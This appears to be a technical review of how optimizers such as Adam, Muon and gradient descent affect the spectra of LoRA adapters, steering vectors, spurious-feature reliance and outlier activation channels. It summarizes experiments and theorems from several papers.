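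Singh also tried an intermediate version, in which all the parameters in one row of a factor share a step size but each row has its own. This version is unaffected by latent rotations, and its error was 0.46, about 30% of the way from Adam to scalar-Adam. Singh attributes that 30% to breaking the symmetry. This estimate may be too high, since sharing a step size within a row also stops Adam from boosting the row's weak entries relative to its strong ones.

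Adam and gradient descent also fit different matrices on real data. Singh filled in missing entries in four satellite and aerial images that record many wavelengths, and compared the fitted matrices at the same training loss. At a very small learning rate, Adam's matrix differed from gradient descent's by 5% to 18%, while Scalar-Adam's differed from gradient descent's by less than 0.1%. Two gradient descent runs at different learning rates differed from each other by less than 0.03%. Adam's matrix had a higher effective rank than gradient descent's on three of the images and a lower one on the fourth. When each method used its best learning rate, neither predicted the missing entries better on every image.

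### Rank-1 adapters avoid the latent rotation

At rank 1, BA is a column b times a row a, and Q is a one-by-one matrix. The only such matrices that preserve length are 1 and −1, so a latent rotation can only flip the signs of both b and a. Flipping a gradient's sign leaves its square unchanged, so Adam's step only changes sign, and the product ba is the same throughout training with or without the flip. Singh confirmed on larger factors that Adam is unaffected by changes that only flip signs and reorder the latent coordinates.

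A rank-1 adapter trained with Adam still depends on the model's own coordinates. On the first step, the gradient for b is

Gaᵀ

which is the gradient that a steering vector at the layer's output would get if each token counted in proportion to how far its activation points along a. Adam replaces this vector with its signs, so b starts out with entries of equal size. The calculations for steering vectors therefore apply to the direction that b writes, and rotating the residual stream can change Adam's result.

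In a rank-1 adapter, as with a steering vector, Muon's first step gives b the same direction as gradient descent's. Later steps can differ because Muon normalizes the updates to b and a separately, which changes their relative speeds. The product of b and a has only one nonzero singular value under every optimizer, so the spread of its singular values can't differ. A rank-1 adapter would therefore be a good place to start comparing Adam with gradient descent, because it isolates the effect of the model's coordinates.

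### Muon spreads an adapter's effect more evenly

At higher ranks, latent rotations affect neither Muon nor gradient descent, but the two optimizers differ in how they treat strong and weak directions. Qu and colleagues report that Muon's bias toward uniform singular values also appears in the weights of adapters trained with it.

Much of this evenness could come from the first few steps. With B at zero, Muon's first step gives

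BA = −ηUVᵀA

where UVᵀ has eight singular values of 1, provided that the gradient has eight directions of meaningful size. The singular values of BA are then η times those of A. For a random A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the largest is only about 9% bigger than the smallest, which makes the stable rank a little over 7 out of a possible 8. Adam's step can be much less even. If one direction dominates the gradient, it determines the sign of nearly every entry of GAᵀ, and the matrix of signs is then close to rank 1.

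Muon's adapters performed about as well as Adam's. With rank-8 adapters on Llama 2-7B, accuracy on grade-school math problems was 59.6% with both optimizers. On a coding test it was 29.5% with Muon and 27.9% with Adam, and each optimizer's results varied by about a percentage point between seeds. Muon's adapters also turned the model's weights less, with a cosine distance from the original weights 0.15 to 0.8 times Adam's. An even spectrum therefore means that weak directions make up more of the change, not necessarily that the change is larger.

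### Uniform growth

The first step doesn't explain why the spectrum should stay even. Muon equalizes the updates to B and A separately, and the product of two matrices can have a less even spectrum than either one. For example, if B and A are both diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the singular values of BA have a ratio of 4 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for each factor.

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, found that the product's spectrum stays even with Muon. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-Base, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and of LLaMA-3.2-1B, to follow instructions. With Muon, the eight singular values of each product grew at almost the same rate, and the effective rank stayed close to 8 across all layers. With AdamW, the larger singular values often grew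 faster than the rest, though not in every matrix.

They explain this using a simpler problem, in which the adapter must match a fixed target matrix Y:

minimize ½‖BA − Y‖²

Suppose that B and A already line up with the singular directions of Y. Each direction then has a strength b in B and a strength a in A, and its singular value in the product is w = ab. Muon raises a and b at the same constant speed however large the gradient is, so from a start near zero both equal ηt after t steps, and

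w = (ηt)²

This formula doesn't involve the target. Every direction grows at the same rate until it reaches its own target and stops, so the smallest singular value finishes first. Under gradient descent, w grows at a rate proportional to

w(s − w)

where s is the direction's target. Growth starts off exponential, and directions with large targets grow much faster.

Alignment is the difficult part of the proof because a real run doesn't start with BA aligned with the directions of Y. Kang and colleagues prove that if B starts at zero and A has small random entries, BA stays nearly aligned with those directions, with high probability. The square roots of BA's singular values then grow at almost equal speeds. The theorem applies to a version of Muon with infinitely small steps and no momentum. It also assumes that the rank of Y is at least the adapter's rank and that the loss is equally curved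 in every direction, which isn't true of a language model. Experiments on RoBERTa and LLaMA suggest that the pattern holds without these assumptions.

In one test, Y has singular values of 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7. The growth formulas predict what the adapter looks like when each optimizer has halved the initial loss, assuming the adapter's singular values start at one millionth under gradient descent.

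| | Muon | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values at half the initial loss | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.5, 0.7 | 4.3, 0.02, the rest below 0.001 |
| Stable rank at half the initial loss | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Stable rank at zero loss | 1.6 | 1.6 |

When both adapters have reached the same loss partway through training, gradient descent's uses almost only the strongest direction, while Muon's has already finished learning the two weakest. If those directions carry different features, the two adapters would change different features. But this problem has only one best product of the adapter's two matrices, so the difference disappears once both methods finish. Their stable ranks converge to the same value, Muon's from above and gradient descent's from below.

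Equal growth can also be a disadvantage. Kang and colleagues note that if the useful change has a lower rank than the adapter, Muon may amplify directions that the task doesn't need.

### Why comparisons of rank seem to disagree

In Singh's sensing experiment, Adam found matrices of much higher rank than gradient descent did. In Kang and colleagues' adapters, the spectrum was often less even with AdamW than with Muon. These findings are compatible because Adam can fall between gradient descent and Muon, as it did in Singh's small transformers. After 1,500 steps of training those transformers, the change in the product of each head's query and key matrices had an average effective rank of 12.3 with gradient descent, 17.1 with Adam and 17.8 with Muon.

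When Singh instead compared the models at the same training loss, the effective rank was 17.3 for Adam and 14.3 for Muon. Muon had not fit the data as closely after 1,500 steps, and its effective rank fell as training went on. Uniform growth predicts this decline, since the weak directions stop growing while the strong ones continue. Part of any difference between adapters' spectra could therefore reflect how far each run had progressed.

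The optimizer's effect also depends on the data. Muon had the lowest effective rank of all nine optimizers on the sensing problem, where the hidden matrix had exactly three directions. Singh then added many weak directions to the hidden matrix. Muon recovered it better than gradient descent until those directions made up about 4% of the matrix's squared size, and worse after that. The differences between optimizers also varied by image. On an image with many weak directions, the effective rank was about 14 with gradient descent, 28 with Adam and 36 with Muon. On an image with fewer, it was about 6 with gradient descent, 11 with Adam and 10 with Muon.

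Whether Adam concentrates or spreads an adapter's effect depends on how simple the pattern of signs in the gradient is. In the two-by-two example, all the entries of the gradient had the same sign, so Adam's step had only one direction while gradient descent's had two. The signs in a large gradient usually form a more complicated pattern, and a matrix with a complicated pattern of plus and minus ones has many singular values of similar size. In Singh's successful sensing runs with signum, the largest singular value accounted for only 10% to 24% of an update's squared size.

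When a language model adapter is trained for one pass over the data, Muon should usually produce a more even spectrum than Adam, because such runs tend to stop before the strong directions have finished growing. The comparison with gradient descent is less certain. The evidence that gradient descent produces a lower rank than Adam comes from experiments on sensing, images and small transformers, none of which trained an adapter on a pretrained language model.

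### "LoRA with Muon" names several algorithms

Qu and colleagues use the name LoRA-Muon for ordinary Muon applied to B and A separately, as Kang and colleagues and Singh also do. Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, give the same name to a different algorithm, which equalizes the change in the product. To first order, that change is

(ΔB)A + B(ΔA)

where ΔB and ΔA are the steps for the two factors. They look for the step that lowers the loss most while limiting the spectral norm of each term to η/2. In this report's notation, the step for B is

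ΔB = −(η/2) T(∇S^(−1/2)) S^(−1/2)

Here ∇ is the gradient for B, S is AAᵀ, and T sets every nonzero singular value of a matrix to 1. The factors of S^(−1/2) cancel the uneven scaling that A introduces.

Suppose that A is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, B is zero, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the identity, so that both directions would lower the loss equally fast. The first change to BA then has these proportions:

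| Method | Change along the two directions |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on each factor | 9 to 1 |
| Adam on each factor | 3 to 1 |
| Muon on each factor | 3 to 1 |
| Cesista and colleagues' version | 1 to 1 |

A randomly initialized A is nearly even, so the versions' first steps in an ordinary run would differ much less than this. The versions could differ more as training makes the factors uneven.

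They also differ in whether the update to the product depends on how the product is split into factors. Doubling A and halving B leaves the product unchanged, and so does rotating the latent coordinates. With Muon on each factor, the rotation doesn't affect the update to the product, but the rescaling does. Muon's steps have a fixed size, so doubling one factor doubles the change that a step in the other makes to the product. Cesista and colleagues prove that no invertible mixing of the latent coordinates, including rotation and rescaling, affects the update in their version. The proof assumes that both factors have full rank, which isn't true at LoRA's usual start, where B is zero.

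Cesista and colleagues compare their method with Spectron and LoRA-RITE. Spectron equalizes the updates to the factors separately and then chooses the step size from the factors' current spectral norms, so rescaling the factors affects it. LoRA-RITE works in different coordinates, and a simplified version of it makes exactly the same update as Cesista and colleagues' method. The full version also keeps running averages of squared gradients, as Adam does. In one test, they multiplied one factor by 9 and divided the other by 9, then compared runs with and without a correction that rebalances the factors. The correction changed validation loss by 0.02 for Spectron and by less than 0.0001 for their own method.

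Qu and colleagues also tested a version of ordinary Muon that computes UVᵀ more accurately. It slightly improved their adapters' average score on language understanding tasks with T5-Base and slightly lowered it on Llama 2-7B, but both changes were small enough to be noise.

A result about one of these algorithms may not hold for another. The uniform-growth theorem covers Muon applied to each factor separately. Cesista and colleagues' version directly equalizes each of the two terms in the product's change, so it may produce an even spectrum for a simpler reason. However, they measured validation loss and the best learning rate, not the spectra of the trained products, and they trained small character-level models on Shakespeare instead of fine-tuning pretrained ones. So far, the evidence that Muon gives language model adapters a more even spectrum comes from applying it to B and A separately.

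## When the useful features are known, do optimizers pick different ones?

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which features could fit the training data, so it is hard to tell which ones an optimizer favored. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting two features in the training data that both predict the right answer, then testing the trained model on inputs where the two disagree. In these experiments, models trained with Adam, Muon and gradient descent often rely on different features. Which optimizer leads to the better feature depends on the task.

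A spurious feature, such as a grassy background in photographs of cows, can predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The core feature, in this case the cow itself, predicts the right answer everywhere. Simplicity bias is a tendency to rely on the simplest feature that fits the training data.

### A colored patch and a digit

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Every zero had a small red patch in the corner and the other digits had a green patch, so the network could use shape or color. They then swapped the colors in the test images.

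| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the colors swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Agreement with a linear classifier | 95.5% | 84% |

A network that used only the patch would get every swapped image wrong. Both networks therefore used the digit to some extent, and Adam's used it more. Both runs stopped at a training loss of 0.005, so a difference in how well they fit the data doesn't explain the gap. (The paper gives no spread across seeds for this experiment.)

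Part of the reason may be that the patch covers only four pixels, while the digit covers many more. Sign descent favors a feature spread over many inputs more than gradient descent does, as in the four-coordinate example for steering vectors.

### Why Adam can learn a bent boundary

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that a different mechanism can arise in data with only two informative coordinates. One class forms a single cluster to the left of the origin. The other forms two clusters to the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both.

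The network has one layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs w·x when that is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron adds to or subtracts from the score for the right-hand class, and training changes only the input weights w. A data point affects a neuron's gradient only if the neuron is active on it.

A neuron that adds to the score and points right, tilted slightly upward, is active on nearly all of both right-hand clusters. Both clusters pull it to the right, while their upward and downward pulls almost cancel. The tilt makes the neuron active on slightly more of the upper cluster, which leaves a small upward pull. In one of the paper's settings, the pull on a neuron tilted by 10 degrees is proportional to about (31, 1).

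Gradient descent moves the neuron along (31, 1), which is only about 2 degrees above horizontal. As the neuron's tilt shrinks, so does the upward pull, and the neuron ends up pointing straight right. Sign descent turns (31, 1) into (1, 1) and pulls the neuron toward 45 degrees. The upward pull is still positive there, so the neuron stays at that angle. Under sign descent, neurons that start with a downward tilt end up 45 degrees below horizontal.

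With sign descent, the network therefore has separate neurons for the upper and lower clusters, and its boundary bends. With gradient descent, every neuron lies along the horizontal axis, so the network does not use the second coordinate and its boundary is a straight line.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a loss that is linear in the network's output, and a certain range of cluster positions. Adam still learned a bent boundary in experiments with 5,000 points, the usual classification loss and momentum. At comparable training loss, its accuracy on new data was only 0.32 percentage points higher, or about 0.6 when the clusters were closer together. So two networks can use different coordinates and have almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

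Training in batches of 50 made Adam's boundary less bent, which fits the earlier calculation that noise between batches can make Adam behave more like gradient descent.

### When the core feature is harder to learn

In another of Vasudeva and colleagues' tasks, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always determines the label, and the digit matches the label 95% of the time. Accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle that each network handled worst was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks mostly followed the digit.

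They then retrained only the last layer, on data where the digit no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for the SGD network and 84.7% for the Adam network. So the hidden layers of both networks already contained a good deal of information about the vehicle that the original outputs hardly used. A researcher who checked only what information the activations contained would have found the vehicle represented in both networks and might have wrongly concluded that both relied on it.

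A third task uses 50 binary inputs, each 1 or −1. The label depends on eight of them and is positive when

x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₈ ≥ 0

A ninth input is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time. At the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD. The gap depended on the starting weights. With PyTorch's default initialization it was smaller, with accuracies of 97.3% for Adam and 95.6% for SGD.

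Networks trained with Adam also learned the shortcut early but later dropped most of it, while those trained with SGD kept it. A comparison that stopped early could therefore have missed much of the difference, which matters for short fine-tuning runs.

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out that this core feature is easy to start learning because x₁ alone helps predict the label. In a strict parity task, where the label is the product of all the relevant inputs, no smaller set of them helps. Adam's advantage on the eight-input rule may not extend to core features based on strict parity.

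Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks, using ResNet-50 for two image datasets and BERT for two text datasets. This is closer to training an intervention, although they updated all the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset (spurious feature) | Average, SGD | Average, Adam | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.7 | 86.3 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
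| CelebA (gender, when classifying hair color) | 93.7 | 94.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI (negation words) | 80.2 | 81.8 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments (mentions of demographic groups) | 73.0 | 83.7 | 43.7 | 69.6 |

The differences on images are small compared with the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD was also much worse on average, so it may simply have fit the task badly. MultiNLI is the most convincing case, because average accuracy differs by only 1.6 points while worst-group accuracy differs by 12.8. Still, the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data instead of comparing them at the same training loss, and they tried few learning rates.

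### A small rotation can reverse Adam's advantage

Adam's bent boundary depends on how the data line up with the coordinate axes. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated the same kind of clusters by 5.6 degrees about the origin, which keeps the distances between points the same and so makes the task no harder. Gradient descent's boundary turned with the data, but Adam's became a straight line, and a worse one than gradient descent's.

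The rotation changes the signs of the gradient. With the cluster positions in this experiment, and before the rotation, the pull on most neurons lies within 5.6 degrees of the horizontal axis. It can lie on either side, and the sign of its second entry is what separates upward-tilted neurons from downward-tilted ones under sign descent. Rotating by 5.6 degrees therefore puts nearly all the pulls on the same side. For example,

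(20, −1) becomes about (20, 1)

so the step changes from (1, −1) to (1, 1). Most neurons that add to the score now move along (1, 1) from the start, and most that subtract from it move along (−1, −1). A few steeply tilted neurons first step in another direction before they turn the same way as the rest. In the end no neuron specializes in one cluster any more, and the boundary is the line x₁ = −x₂.

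That line doesn't depend on the angle of rotation. It is about 39 degrees from gradient descent's boundary after a 5.6-degree rotation and coincides with it after a 45-degree rotation.

DePavia and colleagues prove that for any rotation other than a multiple of 90 degrees, some arrangement of the clusters makes sign descent learn this line. Smaller rotations require more extreme arrangements. The experiment at 5.6 degrees does not meet the conditions of their proof, but sign descent and Adam both learned the predicted line, even when the network had bias terms and trainable output weights.

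The bent boundary returned, and turned with the data, when Adam ran in coordinates aligned with the main directions along which gradients vary. Those directions came from gradients computed at many random parameter settings. Restoring the boundary also required raising ε, Adam's stability constant, from 10⁻⁸ to 3. Raising ε without changing the coordinates made the boundary nearly straight even on unrotated data.

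Adam finds richer features on images, where the coordinates are pixels and a feature such as a patch occupies a few of them. The residual stream's coordinates have no such meaning, so the image result gives little reason to expect Adam to find richer features there. One could try DePavia and colleagues' change of coordinates on a steering vector, which has only a few thousand parameters.

### How strong is the misleading feature?

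In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found that SGD did better than both Adam and Muon on a task much like the colored patch task. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that encoded the digit, so the shape and the pixel's position each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

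Test images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit showed which feature each network used. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the shape more often than the pixel, while the Muon network did the opposite. The SGD network still relied more on the shape after training for ten times as long. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so again both features were present and the networks differed in how much they used each one.

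The researchers then varied the brightness of the pixel and recorded each optimizer's best accuracy on images without it. SGD was more accurate than Muon when the pixel was dim, but Muon overtook it as the pixel became brighter. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. In that test, a bright pixel also hurt SGD more than it hurt Adam.

Dragutinović and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network that starts near zero. Its features grow as the singular values did in Kang and colleagues' analysis, strongest first under gradient descent and all at the same rate under Muon. Suppose the digit has strength 4 and the pixel has strength 2 when dim and 8 when bright. If gradient descent starts each feature at one millionth, the growth formulas give these amounts when the loss has fallen by half:

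| | Gradient descent: digit, pixel | Muon: digit, pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Dim pixel | 1.55, 0.002 | 1, 1 |
| Bright pixel | 0.002, 3.10 | 2, 2 |

Gradient descent relies almost entirely on the stronger feature, which helps when the pixel is dim and hurts when it is bright. Muon uses both features equally in either case.

This linear model doesn't explain the preferences that the real networks had at the end of training. In the model, both optimizers eventually learn both features in full, and a weaker feature never overtakes a stronger one. The real networks' preferences still differed when training ended, and Muon's relied more on the pixel even though SGD's relied more on the digit. Separately, the brightness sweep compares peak accuracies, which the optimizers may have reached at different training losses.

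Adam did better than SGD with the colored patch and worse with the bright pixel, possibly because the spurious features differ in strength. The difference in architecture may also matter. In Vasudeva and colleagues' fully connected network, the patch has its own input weights, and sign descent moves them no more than it moves the many weights for the digit. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so Adam may lose that advantage. Neither paper tests this.

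**Shared structure.** Another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues provides stronger evidence that different optimizers lead to different solutions. They used a linear network with seven input formats, each with its own encoder, and seven output formats, each with its own decoder. All the formats share one hidden layer. For every pairing of an input format with an output format, the task is to map the same four numbers to the same four fixed vectors. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings.

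The networks trained with SGD and the simplified Muon both fit these 14 pairings essentially perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave the right answer on pairings left out of training. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, just enough for the task, while the Muon network's hidden layer had a much higher rank.

Under gradient descent, a solution that all the pairings share grows faster than separate solutions for each pairing, because it receives gradient from all of them. Muon removes this advantage by equalizing the size of the updates. Simplicity bias helps in this case because the simplest solution is also the general one.

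They found a similar pattern in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, but not with Muon, Adam or AdamW, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen. The SGD-trained model lost this ability when they added layer normalization or the usual feed-forward layers, or trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Language models use all three, so this result is weak evidence about them.

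### Muon on larger networks

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) view Muon more favorably in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. In their main experiments, they trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer, on about a million photographs, and GPT-2 on web text, without planting features in the data. They then tested the image networks on photographs with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion, and GPT-2 on text with typing errors.

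| | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on corrupted text (lower is better) | not tested | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| ViT-S, average margin at the last layer | 2.74 | 3.13 | 3.29 |
| ViT-S, effective rank of activations | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| GPT-2, effective rank of activations | not tested | 11.1 | 16.0 |

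Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Unlike in the earlier theorems, the margin here is averaged over examples and is not divided by the size of the weights. The effective ranks are averaged over layers.

Muon has the best figure in every row, but its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is small, and SGD was slightly better on that model for blur and digital distortion. In a single run on the larger GPT-2 Medium, Muon's effective rank was only slightly higher than Adam's (29.7 vs. 28.3). A high effective rank also doesn't guarantee robustness, since ViT-S trained with SGD had a higher effective rank than ViT-S trained with Adam but was less accurate on corrupted images.

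Ruan and colleagues gave each optimizer the same training budget and tuned its learning rate separately, but did not match the models' training loss. Muon often trains faster, so its models may have been better at the original task too. A model that predicts clean text better will usually predict text with typos better, regardless of which features it uses.

They do compare optimizers at matched loss in a theorem about a one-layer classifier. Its classes come in blocks, such as dogs, and each block contains several classes, such as beagles and golden retrievers. Every input has a shared part of strength a, which identifies the block, and a specific part of strength b, which identifies the class. Suppose that a = b and each block has 100 classes. The formulas in their proof then imply the following ratios between how far the correct class's score exceeds two kinds of competitor:

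| | Same block : different block |
|---|---|
| Muon | 1 : 1.09 |
| Adam (as sign descent) | 1 : 2 |
| Gradient descent, at the start | 1 : 2 |

The classifier trained with Adam separates beagles from cars twice as strongly as from retrievers, while the one trained with Muon separates both pairs almost equally. Because Adam can lower the loss by separating blocks of classes, it reaches any given loss with a smaller gap between beagles and retrievers than Muon does. This gap is the margin, since a beagle's closest competitor is in the same block.

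Ruan and colleagues prove that as the numbers of blocks and of classes per block grow large, Muon has both a larger margin and a higher effective rank than Adam at every training loss. Muon also exceeds gradient descent on both measures until the loss becomes extremely small. The proof covers versions of Adam and Muon without momentum. In its setup, the shared and specific parts are perpendicular, which makes Muon's equal treatment especially effective.

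### Which claims carry over to interventions

The best-supported claim across these tasks is that the optimizer can change which features a network relies on even when the training loss is about the same. The tasks with the colored patch, the binary inputs and the shared hidden layer all support it. Theory and results from several kinds of network also give good support to the claim that Muon learns strong and weak features at more equal rates than gradient descent.

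No optimizer reliably avoids spurious features. Gradient descent does well when the core feature is stronger than the spurious one or when many examples share it, and Adam's advantage can disappear after a small rotation. The studies also use "simple" in different senses. Vasudeva and colleagues call gradient descent's solution simple because its boundary is nearly straight, while Dragutinović and colleagues call it simple because the network learns one feature at a time, strongest first. A bright pixel is simple in both senses, but the shape of a digit can be the stronger feature without being the easier one to separate with a straight line.

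None of these studies trained a steering vector or a LoRA adapter, and most trained networks that had to learn their features from scratch. A frozen language model already has its features, so training an intervention can only determine which of them it uses. A plain steering vector can't be trained to respond to one feature of the prompt rather than another, so the experiments with patches and pixels are more relevant to adapters than to steering vectors.

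Learning features one at a time also requires a product of two trained matrices that both start small. A steering vector has no such product. An adapter does, but only B starts at zero, while A starts with random entries of ordinary size. Gradient descent should therefore grow each feature roughly in proportion to its strength at first. In the example with the bright pixel, the pixel would at first grow about twice as fast as the digit. In the network that starts near zero, the pixel was over 1,000 times as large as the digit by the time the loss had halved. Gradient descent's preference for the stronger feature should therefore be much milder in an adapter than in these networks, at least early in training.

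Planting features would work for adapters too. Researchers could train adapters with different optimizers on polite medical questions, match their training losses, and compare their effects on blunt medical questions and polite cooking questions.

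## Does the optimizer that trained the base model matter too?

The pretraining optimizer helps shape the features that steering vectors and adapters can use. Developers pretrained most open models with Adam or AdamW, but some recent ones, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, with Muon or a variant of it. Models pretrained with Adam differ from those pretrained with Muon in their weights, their activations and how they respond to fine-tuning. The fine-tuning optimizer affects performance less when training a low-rank adapter, but adapters trained with different optimizers may still use different features.

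### How Adam produces outlier channels

Many transformers have outlier channels, a few coordinates of the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and stay the same from text to text. Researchers often measure them by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for Gaussian entries and close to the model's width when one channel dominates.

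Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters:

| Optimizer | Kurtosis of activations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (similar to Adam without momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others. OrthoAdam is the researchers' own method. It multiplies each gradient g by a fixed random rotation Q, computes Adam's step for the rotated gradient, and rotates the step back:

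step = Qᵀ Adam(Qg)

The model itself stays in its usual coordinates. Its perplexity is almost the same as with Adam, so good performance doesn't seem to require outlier channels.

Rotation matters because a large activation isn't necessarily an outlier. If a direction lies along one channel of a 4,096-wide model, an activation of 100 in that direction puts all 100 on that channel. If the direction is spread evenly over all the channels, each gets only 100/64, or about 1.6. An outlier channel therefore needs both a large activation and something that lines it up with a single coordinate. Adam can do the lining up because it scales the step for each weight separately. (For the same reason, low kurtosis under OrthoAdam doesn't rule out a large direction spread over many channels.)

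Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models were those acting on the outlier channels, so Adam must have moved those weights unusually far. He, Noci and colleagues found in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024) that outliers shrink with a lower learning rate or a larger ε, Adam's stability constant. A larger ε limits how much Adam enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients, so those enlarged steps probably help create the outliers. It's less clear why the growth concentrates in so few channels.

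Adam isn't the only cause of high kurtosis. Kaul and colleagues' low kurtosis with OrthoAdam also depended on two changes to the architecture. The first lets an attention head attend to nothing, whereas the usual softmax forces its attention weights to add up to 1. Without this change, kurtosis rose to 323. The second replaces the separate learned scale for each channel in the normalization layers with one shared scale. Bringing back the separate scales raised kurtosis to 381, which makes sense because they, like Adam, treat channels individually.

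He and colleagues reduced kurtosis without either change by using SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated basis learned from the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary normalization layers, switching from AdamW to SOAP at the same ε reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8. With a redesigned transformer block that lacks the usual normalization layers, kurtosis was 12.0 with AdamW and 1.2 with SOAP. These kurtosis figures aren't comparable with Kaul and colleagues' because the two groups define kurtosis slightly differently.

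Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that randomly rotating all the parameters together made Adam 16% slower at training GPT-2. Rotating each layer to match the singular directions of its gradient made training faster than in the usual coordinates. So the usual coordinates help Adam, but they aren't the best ones available.

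Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models optimized with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models optimized with Adam on four benchmarks, though slightly higher kurtosis on at least one other. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) suggests that architecture matters too. Models with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax, had kurtosis below 10, while a softmax-based model's kurtosis peaked above 30.

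Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier channels carry no meaningful feature of the input, because these channels are the same for every text. *S2D* (2026) takes the more moderate view that the dominant directions in a model's weights do carry meaning and only their extreme size is an artifact of optimization.

Outliers could affect an adapter either way. Suppose one channel has a value of 100 and the other 4,095 have values of about 1. The large channel then makes up 71% of the activation's squared length, so it usually dominates what a random row of A reads. If its value hardly changes from token to token, the adapter starts out adding nearly the same vector everywhere, much like a steering vector. (Most adapters read activations after a normalization layer, whose learned scales may shrink the outlier.)

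Outliers also interfere with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activations into features from a large dictionary. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that outliers can leave most dictionary entries unusable before the autoencoder is trained. Outliers make the average activation very large, so entries that point away from the average never activate, and entries that point along it activate on every input. The dictionary could therefore be missing a feature that an intervention uses.

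### Sparser activations with AdamW, more even weights with Muon

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained two copies of GPT-2 small on 8 billion tokens, one with AdamW and one with Muon. The average stable rank of the weights across all linear layers was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. This fits Muon's update rule, which takes equal steps along strong and weak directions.

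The activations differed too. Liu and colleagues measured how evenly an activation x is spread over its d coordinates:

‖x‖₁ / (√d ‖x‖₂)

This measure is the cosine between x and its signs, which was used earlier to measure how far a sign step departs from the gradient. It is 1 when all d entries of x have the same size and 1/√d when only one is nonzero, so lower values mean sparser activations. Activations were sparser with AdamW, especially the inputs to each layer.

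They explain this with a bound on a layer's output. If y = Wx, then

largest entry of y ≤ (largest entry of W) × ‖x‖₁

Sign descent limits the largest entry of each change to the weight matrix W, and Liu and colleagues argue that training with it also tends to keep the activation vector x small in ‖x‖₁. For a given Euclidean length, ‖x‖₁ is smallest when x is sparse. Muon's norm gives a bound with ‖x‖₂ instead of ‖x‖₁, which doesn't favor sparse activations.

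The bound alone doesn't establish this, because if the weights are small, a layer can produce a large output only if ‖x‖₁ is large, which would favor dense activations instead. The experiments are more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with five optimizers, including two they derived from other matrix norms. Inputs were consistently sparser with the three optimizers whose bound contains ‖x‖₁.

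They also suspect models trained with Muon memorize more and learn general patterns less well. They trained models on text in which half the blocks had their tokens shuffled, so the models could learn those blocks only by memorizing them. The Muon model correctly predicted 65.0% of next tokens in shuffled text and 88.9% in ordinary text, compared with 55.8% and 90.1% for the AdamW model. But the Muon model also reached a much lower training loss (1.14 vs. 1.44), so at least part of its lead on shuffled text could come from fitting the data more closely.

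### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer

Fine-tuning usually makes a model worse at what it learned in pretraining, which researchers call forgetting. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of two GPT-2 models, one pretrained with AdamW and the other with Muon, on math, instructions and code, trying several learning rates per optimizer. At a given loss on the new task, each model always forgot least when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. Models fine-tuned with SGD could learn the new tasks but forgot considerably more.

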